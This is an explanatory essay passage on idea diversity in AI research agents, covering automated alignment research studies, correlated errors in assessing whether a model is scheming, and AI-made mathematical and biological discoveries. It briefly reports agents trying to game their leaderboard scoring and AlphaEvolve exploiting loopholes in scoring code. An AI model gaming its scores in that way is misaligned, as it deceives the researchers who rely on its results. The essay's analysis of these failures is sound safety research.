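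A closer comparison, of research on teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones (continual learning), found a much larger gap. This matches the "far fewer novel concepts" reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test setups they had built themselves.

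The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods, while the agent studies had not been selected this way. The agents' community also came to give negative results as much credit as positive ones. Both differences would widen the gap even if agents and people started with equally original ideas, though probably not enough to explain a gap as large as 20% versus 90%.

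In the study's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores also crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. This is the same risk as in a greedy search, spread across a whole community. Each agent sensibly builds on the best result so far, but together they test fewer alternatives.

Groups of agents can still make discoveries. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes a system in which agents from different model families chose their own directions without a central coordinator. The agents obtained new results on five mathematical problems, including new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. These agents had a clear goal and could check a construction by computer, whereas the agents studying continual learning also had to decide what was worth discovering.

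## Agents that do alignment research

Some alignment problems can be scored as easily as a Kaggle competition, and research agents can work on them in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs), its name for Claude models with tools for running experiments and sharing results. Agents in the first study made more progress when they started in different directions, but different starting ideas gave no detectable benefit in the second.

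### Training a strong model from a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face later, when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a base model with 4 billion. On the main dataset, they had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

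PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the same student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would score 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

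This comparison favors the agents. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions on the test data unlimited times and see the PGR each time, so their best score partly reflects choosing the best of many tries on the same questions. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, the latter still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse.

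### The same prompt or different starting points

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Agents in the undirected team all got the same prompt, while each agent in the directed team got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. After that, the agents chose their own ideas and experiments and could read one another's findings on a shared forum.

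The researchers tracked variety by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, they computed the entropy, in bits, of the active agents' distribution across the families.

If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. If six agents work on self-training and the other three in one family each, it is

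(6/9) × log₂(9/6) + 3 × (1/9) × log₂ 9 = 0.39 + 1.06 ≈ 1.4 bits

In effective numbers, the first team is pursuing 9 kinds of idea and the second only 2.7.

The undirected agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced. The directed agents stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The undirected team still reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.69. Its narrow search therefore hurt its results, but they were still far better than those from tuning the known methods.

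The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about variety. First, it had only one team of each kind, and the nine agents' results are not independent tests because the agents read each other's findings. Second, the starting points contained human knowledge. An agent told to look inside the model may do well because that is good advice, even if every other agent gets the same advice.

The entropy measure compares the agents at a single moment, so a team that moved together through all eleven families would score zero throughout. It also cannot detect differences within a family.

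### Ideas written in advance

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress. These trials were smaller than the main experiment, but they are the closest either study comes to testing hypothesis generation by itself.

The pool was heavily skewed toward a few directions, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate between models reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, much like the prompting ideas that lost their appeal once researchers carried them out. An agent committed to a list keeps spending time on such ideas, while an agent free to choose can drop a direction after one bad result. Because both problems were present, the trials can't show how much of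 the loss came from low variety.

A search algorithm could force variety by repeatedly returning to neglected families of methods. Wen and colleagues considered this but preferred to leave the choice to the agent, because such an algorithm uses only the final score. If a promising method fails because one setting made training unstable, the algorithm may abandon the whole family, whereas an agent can read the training logs, change the setting and try again. People and models drop some ideas after a careless first test, and more varied proposals would not bring those ideas back.

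### An "alien" idea and a null result

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive, but they call a few "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It scores each training example on four things:

- whether the weak teacher's label can be predicted from the strong model's embedding of the example
- whether the nearest examples in the strong model's embedding space have the same label
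- how closely packed the examples are in that region
- whether the teacher was moderately uncertain, as opposed to very sure or completely unsure

The method keeps the half of the examples with the highest combined scores and trains the strong model on those. It rests on the odd idea that a label is more trustworthy if it fits how a more capable model already organizes the data. The individual signals are less strange, since looking at an example's neighbors is a common way to find wrong labels. The researchers called the idea "alien" based on their own impression and did not measure its novelty. They also found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

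Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on a production model. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then uses the student to improve the estimates. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the experiments, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a single-letter answer was too crude a way to elicit the model's own preferences. They also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. If so, a team could explore many families and still find only methods that work in one setting.

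### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten problems instead of one, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). All of these already have public benchmarks.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to known methods. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods for training a small model, each given about 30 minutes on one GPU, and posted the results to a shared leaderboard. The score combined three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general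 abilities were disqualified.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In both studies, some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

The agents' ideas were highly uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the dominant literature on each failure, not to post-training, but neither study compared agents before and after post-training. On jailbreaks and overconfident answers, however, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once preference optimization was working better.

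For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. On three of the seven, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

This is weak evidence about whose ideas were better, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. The agents also had about 150 scored methods per failure, while the researchers had about four. If both groups' scores came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would lie, on average, 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four 1.0. The agents would usually win even though their ideas were no better on average. Testing many ideas is still an advantage of agents,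 which cost about $4 an hour to run, as long as a reliable score is available to pick the best one.

### Does a broader search do better?

Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explore does not correlate with their progress. Their main evidence is that the variety of methods stayed roughly flat over time, with a slight decline, while the best score kept improving. This is a weak test because the best score so far can never go down, so it would rise alongside almost any measure of variety.

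They also observe that the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which they call the exploratory phase. That pattern would appear even if variety made no difference. If the 150 methods were independent draws from one normal distribution, and the average method achieved nothing, the best of the first 37 would be expected to reach 80% of the best of all 150.

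Chen and colleagues came closer to a real test with an experiment on jailbreaks, in which they ran 21 teams of five agents. Seven teams got no human ideas, seven got one that all five agents shared, and seven got a different one for each agent. The teams with five ideas started out more varied than those with a shared idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but their final scores were no better. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

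However, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the value for eleven successive methods when ten belong to one family. A varied start did not help on this problem, but the experiment can't show what lasting variety would have done, because no team had it.

In a larger comparison, thirty runs that started from a human-written proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All of the agents had read the same survey of published methods, so even the unguided ones had plenty of human ideas available. The result concerns who sets the direction, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that it does not test whether human ideas are useful.

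The uniformity doesn't mean that the choice of method was unimportant. In one set of runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited what the agents could propose:

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data the agents could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
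| No restriction | 26.4% |

The second row comes from the run with the most proposals, so trying more variations within a poor family did not make up for the lack of a better one. The unrestricted run's winner also trained the model to match a copy of itself whose internal states had been shifted away from sycophancy. These are single runs, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the agents in the unrestricted run did well with little variety because they had found a good family, and that a team stuck in a bad one would have done badly.

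### Requiring novel ideas

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents away from obvious methods. On sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could test a method only if a judge model with web search rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Surprise meant how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature was to think of the method. Agents could revise and resubmit rejected methods any number of times.

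The filter raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents' winning methods were rated about as novel as the human ideas even without the filter. Part of the increase follows directly from the procedure, because the agents kept revising until a judge model approved, and judge models assess novelty poorly.

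The effect on quality is less clear. The filtered search scored higher than the ordinary one on the sycophancy benchmarks and about the same on the power-seeking benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one model puts another through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. In the audits, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking. On sycophancy, it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training, despite its higher benchmark scores.

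The filter can push agents toward ideas they would otherwise pass over, and at least one of those ideas was better by the measure that nobody had optimized. But each failure had only one filtered run, and the audits had opposite results, so there is no reason to expect an improvement on the next problem. The filter also doesn't keep a team's methods varied, because it evaluates each method separately.

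### Why the two studies differ

The studies are harder to compare than their shared name for the agents suggests.

| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Background material | Code for known methods | Shared survey of the literature |
| Guidance tested | Vague directions | Complete human proposals |
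| Main comparison | One team of each kind | 30 runs of each kind, and 7 teams of each kind on jailbreaks |
| Effect of guidance | Faster progress, higher final score | None detected |

The two studies may disagree largely because they gave agents different types of guidance. The directions that helped in the first study were vague, and the specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance did harm. The second study tested only specific proposals, which the agents were told to implement faithfully before trying anything else, so its null result is compatible with the first study's results for specific ideas. Nobody has tested vague, different directions on the ten failures.

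How much breadth matters also depends on the problem. *AIM* (2026), a paper about how agents should manage their ideas, argues that breadth should matter most when there are many possible directions and only a few come close to the best result. Suppose one of eleven directions works well and nothing indicates which. A team that tries nine has an 82% chance of including the good one, and a team that tries three has a 27% chance. If five of the eleven work well, a team that tries three has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

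Weak-to-strong supervision looks more like the first case. The known methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team had to move beyond them. For the ten failures, the literature already contained workable remedies, and people found them too. On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

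A shared literature review also reduces the need for breadth. The calculation above assumes that the team has no idea which directions are good, and a review of what has worked gives it some idea. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the review and 20.7% without it. But the review covers only published methods. Even the best ordinary sycophancy method left almost three quarters of the gap open, so there may be a much better kind of method that none of the agents tried.

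Chance could also explain much of the difference between conditions. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that independent runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at substantially different scores, and that the gap remains even with much more computing time. Each run tends to stay in one region of similar solutions, which they call an "idea basin". When Chen and colleagues repeated runs, the spread was also larger than the effect of removing the survey or the forum. The first study may have the same problem, because it compared one directed team with one undirected team. The difference of about 0.3 in PGR is large, but nobody knows how much two undirected teams would have differed.

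The newer model is the least supported explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 may be better at noticing when an approach has stopped working, and so need less help to explore different ones. Testing this would require running both models on the same problem. Opus 4.8's proposals are uniform, so they give no sign that it produces more varied ideas.

The first study is good evidence that agents given the same prompt converge. It is also suggestive evidence that this convergence can hurt results on a problem without a good known solution, which fits the results on MLE-bench, where agents did worse after being told to produce similar ideas. The second study shows that convergence can be nearly harmless when the literature already leads to a decent method.

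### The choice of tests

In the second study, variety among the tests had a clearer effect than variety among the ideas. When a team was scored on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

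Even good benchmarks may not show which of the better methods is safest in practice. Chen and colleagues ranked the deception methods by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, where lower scores are safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. On prompt injection, too, reaching the middle of the ranking brought nearly all of the improvement. These results cover only eight methods, but if the pattern holds more widely, the gains a broader search adds at the very top of the ranking may have little practical value.

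Agents can also succeed on a production model when given the right test. Chen and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri audits to score all ten failures together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audits measured the same failures the agent was trying to fix. Still, this went much better than the first study's attempt to transfer a method from small models. Here the agent worked directly on the large model and could change only the training data.

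### Problems without a score

In both studies, people chose the problems and the measures of success. They decided beforehand that weak-to-strong supervision was a useful model of supervising more capable AI, and that PGR was the number to improve. These decisions are also research ideas, arguably the more important ones. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

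Agents may be weaker at this part of the work. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested whether agents could arrive at the ideas behind published papers when given only a research direction. They did particularly badly on papers about benchmarks and evaluation. The test used only 20 papers of each type, and an agent that misses the published idea may still have a good one. But designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring, and agents can't use a leaderboard to correct a poor choice.

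The problem is clearest with unknown failures. When Anthropic announced the second study, it noted that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Agents then have nothing to improve against. Someone first has to guess that a model might behave in a certain way, and then find a situation in which it does.

Variety should be more valuable for guessing about unknown failures than for anything in the two studies. The agents have no literature to lead them to the right family, and a hundred versions of a familiar worry would leave the unfamiliar ones unexamined. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those that appeared in earlier generations of models. That could help with failures that resemble past ones, but it would probably direct attention away from those that don't. Neither study measured how much agents' guesses about unknown failures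 vary, so the case for variety here rests on reasoning alone.

Conceptual questions are harder still. Researchers have to argue about whether an experiment on a deliberately deceptive small model applies to a much more capable one, and a mistaken answer can go uncorrected for years. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even though they can't say exactly how.

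### When the errors are alike

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research that shows whether the next generation is safe. The product of that research is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is covertly pursuing goals of its own, or scheming. Their argument does not require any of the agents to be scheming. It goes as follows:

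1. Researchers can't safely observe whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.
2. Deciding what that evidence implies, and combining many pieces of it, are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
3. Training agents on human approval of such work leaves the errors that people don't notice.
4. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. In this case, the first clear sign of one could be the release of a dangerous model.

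Low variety matters at the second step because agents with the same weights and training may make the same mistakes. Ten papers by such agents may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent papers.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming model would pass every test if the assumption were false. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Another 90 papers that relied on the same assumption would leave the chance at about 9%, while a single paper that didn't rely on it could lower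 the chance a lot.

Variety matters for a different reason in safety assessment than in the rest of the research process. When agents search for a better training method, a lack of variety leaves good ideas untried, but one success makes up for any number of duplicates. Duplicates in a safety assessment are harmful in themselves, because each one makes a mistaken conclusion look better supported.

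The argument gives stronger support to the claim that errors of this kind would be hard to catch than to the claim that agents would make them more often than people do. Bowkis and colleagues say only that shared weights, data and training "may" make AI research more correlated, and they offer no measurement. Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. Evidence that models propose similar ideas is relevant but indirect, since two papers can describe similar experiments and contain unrelated mistakes.

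Post-training would be only part of the reason that agents' errors are correlated. Copies of a base model also share weights and training data, so restoring the base model's variety would not make their errors independent. Post-training can add another shared bias, since agents trained against the same reward model learn to exploit the same flaws.

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as another hard-to-supervise task, which includes judging whether the work as a whole is broad enough. In Anthropic's first study, people could see the agents converging on self-training because they had eleven families to sort the ideas into and a score that showed how much the convergence hurt performance. For a question like whether a model is scheming, there may be no agreed list of approaches, so a research program could narrow without anyone noticing.

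## Discoveries already made with post-trained models

Post-trained models have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. This is the strongest evidence against the worry that post-training removes too much variety, because most of these results would be hard to explain if it left models unable to find unusual ideas. But people had usually chosen the problem, and a computer could usually check the answer.

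### One prompt for each of 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

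*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or one for every 17 problems it tried. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on its construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

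One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on the center line of a vertical strip. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

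None of this shows that the model's ideas are varied. It gave roughly one answer to each of 4,000 different problems, so the variety in the release came largely from the problems. The model made progress on 372 of them (9.3%), but with only one attempt at each, we can't tell whether more attempts would bring progress on other problems or only on the same ones.

A three-hour attempt is also very different from the short samples used to calculate pass@k. The model has time to try an approach, find that it fails and switch to another, so a single attempt can contain a search. The hardest results took larger searches. OpenAI says the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to a *Scientific American*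 report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The full Riemann hypothesis was solved six weeks later, with much more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had planned to work on it since his student days, says he started from two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude toward the comparable situation in the real problem. By his account, Claude then came up with much of what followed and "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, the argument chains together many copies of one construction to imitate a step that is easy in a related problem but has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

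An expert's direction may supply the variety that a narrow model lacks. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a vague starting point was enough to keep a team from converging. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog, Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot say how much of this is due to skill and how much to access to better models and more computing. The proof is therefore better evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together than of what Claude would have tried alone.

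There is no such doubt about the proof's correctness. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked its 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with Lean's own kernel, the small program that makes the final check of each step, and with a second, independently written kernel. Both accepted the proof. Human understanding of it was less complete. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still depended on thirteen unproved statements.

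A startup called Physical Superintelligence got a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, apparently with less direction. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. This proof also passed Lean's check, and human experts have worked through it and understood it.

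### New ideas and recombined ones

Models that propose research projects rely heavily on combining earlier work, and so do some of the October proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he recognized one of his favorite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model had used it on two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. The quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

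Combining known ideas can produce a real discovery if nobody has seen that they belong together. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls how Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, in 1986. Some papers linked fish oil to the blood's viscosity and others linked viscosity to the syndrome, but none linked fish oil to the syndrome. So the models' tendency to connect existing ideas need not be a weakness. Good and bad connections look alike on paper, but a proof checker removes the bad ones.

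Other October proofs seem to contain ideas that people would not have had. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, saying that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She was reacting on the first night, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

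In 1970, mathematicians learned that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the required kind of formula. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a definition. The model also proved the opposite of what most specialists expected on a problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. A pull toward consensus evidently didn't stop it from reaching an unpopular answer, at least when a proof could show that the answer was right.

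These examples are evidence that post-trained models can produce novel results, but not that they can produce varied ones. Still, a mathematician who needs only one proof would be no worse off if the model wrote the same strange code every time.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument, so results from biology test it more directly. The best-known results come from two systems that King treats as part of the move from models that only predict to agents that carry out research. Papers on both systems have journal versions from 2026, but the details here come from 2025 preprints and accounts.

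*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticize them. A tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks the proposals, and further agents combine or rework the best. One agent groups similar proposals so that the system can remove duplicates, which directly addresses low variety.

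José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. They wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria inside virus-like shells, had spread to so many species. Their experiments had shown that the shells can pick up tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. Co-Scientist gave five ranked hypotheses, and the first was correct. However, Penadés told reporters that the findings needed to reach it had already been published separately. The system still had to combine them, but this was another case of connecting existing findings, and people had supplied a question that could be answered that way.

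In a second test, a Stanford laboratory asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenetic changes, which affect how cells use their genes, in liver scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug target. Drugs against two of these reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, while two drugs the lab's head had chosen did not. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than a scientist. The question also limited how varied the suggestions could be, but this did no obvious harm.

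Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, had more freedom. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave it a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the retina. Robin proposed several mechanisms that a treatment might target, and a judge model compared them and ranked helping retinal cells clear away debris highest. Robin then proposed about 30 drugs. People ran the experiments on cells, and Robin analyzed the data. One of the drugs in the first round worked, a laboratory compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK. In a later round, Robin proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and it worked better.

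Robin's success came partly from narrowing its search after a good result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the math-training problem. Its success also shows that a judge model can be good enough to make a first selection when several candidates are then tested experimentally. But an effect on cells in a dish doesn't show that a drug will work as a treatment, and such effects can be common. If one in five plausible drugs had this effect, ten chosen at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one that did. The result shows that a post-trained model can suggest a useful hypothesis in biology, but not that its choices were much better than an informed person's.

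### Getting variety from a population

A system can also keep a varied set of candidates outside the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), searches for programs that score well on a test. A person supplies a starting program and the scoring code. The system prompts a Gemini model to change programs found so far, then runs and stores the results. It keeps several populations of programs that develop mostly separately, and it preserves some programs for being different even if their scores aren't the best.

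AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It did much worse when it could only modify the original program and not build on its own discoveries. That comparison shows the value of the whole evolutionary process, but it can't separate the benefit of keeping varied programs from the benefit of accumulating improvements.

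Accumulating improvements can by itself make very unlikely ideas reachable. Suppose a solution requires five changes to a program, and the model has a 10% chance of proposing the right one at each step. It would propose all five together only once in 100,000 attempts. But if each change raises the score, the system can keep it and look for the next, which takes about ten attempts per change, or 50 in total. Selection thus changes what the model is likely to propose by determining its next input, which answers the argument that selection only reorders what the model has already produced.

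The shortcut no longer works if the first four changes bring no improvement by themselves. Keeping some programs that are different but not yet better helps, but only if the model proposes such programs. The method also depends on the scoring code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and found that it exploited loopholes in the scoring code when it could. Expert advice in the prompt often improved the results.

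Later systems have tried to do the same with fewer attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) rejects new programs that are too similar to stored ones without running them. It set a record for packing 26 circles into a square after testing only about 150 programs. A circle packing takes a moment to score, so a biologist could not expect the same benefit from 150 experiments.

### Solving a problem and choosing one

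In all of these cases, people had made at least the first choice:

| Result | What people chose | What the AI supplied | What checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October release | The problems | The proofs | Lean, for 42% of the problems |
| Riemann hypothesis | The problem and the initial direction | Much of the argument | Lean |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | The problem | The proof | Lean and human experts |
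| Co-Scientist on bacterial DNA | The question | Five ranked hypotheses | Earlier, unpublished experiments |
| Robin | The disease | A mechanism, drugs and data analysis | Experiments on cells |
| AlphaEvolve | The problem and the scoring code | Programs | The scoring code |

An open problem has already gone through a lot of selection. Someone noticed it, others failed to solve it, and the field came to agree that an answer would matter. Henry Wilton says in the Proofs and Prompts collection that mathematicians built up this stock of problems over decades or even centuries. The model drew on the variety of thousands of people's questions and didn't have to produce that variety itself.

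Many scientists think that models are worse at asking questions than at answering them. King says people are still better at identifying important questions, "rather than merely tractable" ones. A geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, an example from The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), but the answer would probably interest nobody. These opinions are informed but much harder to test than a proof. Rating 4,000 conjectures for importance would take expert judgment, and the value of the best ones might not be clear for years.

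The line between solving and choosing is blurred, however. To prove a long theorem, a model has to guess which intermediate claims are true and which would help, and each guess is a small hypothesis, like Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain. Robin made a larger choice when it settled on a mechanism of disease. These choices differ from choosing a research question mainly in how soon a bad choice shows, which may take an hour for a useless intermediate claim but can take a laboratory years for a useless research program. A model that is good at choices within a problem may not have learned to choose research questions, because it has had far less feedback on them.

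### The failures behind the successes

Published discoveries are a selected sample. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an earlier model. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the announcement didn't include the number of problems the model had failed to solve. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeated a rumor of about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

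The October release was an improvement because OpenAI reported how many problems it had tried. But Leech and colleagues note that the success rate was 9.3%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. A success rate means little unless we know how hard the problems were, and Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected them. There is even less information in biology, where we have a few demonstrations but don't know how many questions the systems failed to answer.

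Even a complete list of failures would not show how much the loss of variety harms discovery. On the roughly 3,600 problems without progress, the model may have kept trying a familiar approach when an unusual one would have worked. The problems may also be too hard for any current model, as they have been for people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give the same unsolved problems to a more varied model with similar skill, or give this one many more attempts and count how many different approaches it tried. A success doesn't show the harm either. It shows that the model could still produce at least one good idea after post-training, but a more varied model might have found that idea sooner, or found a better one.

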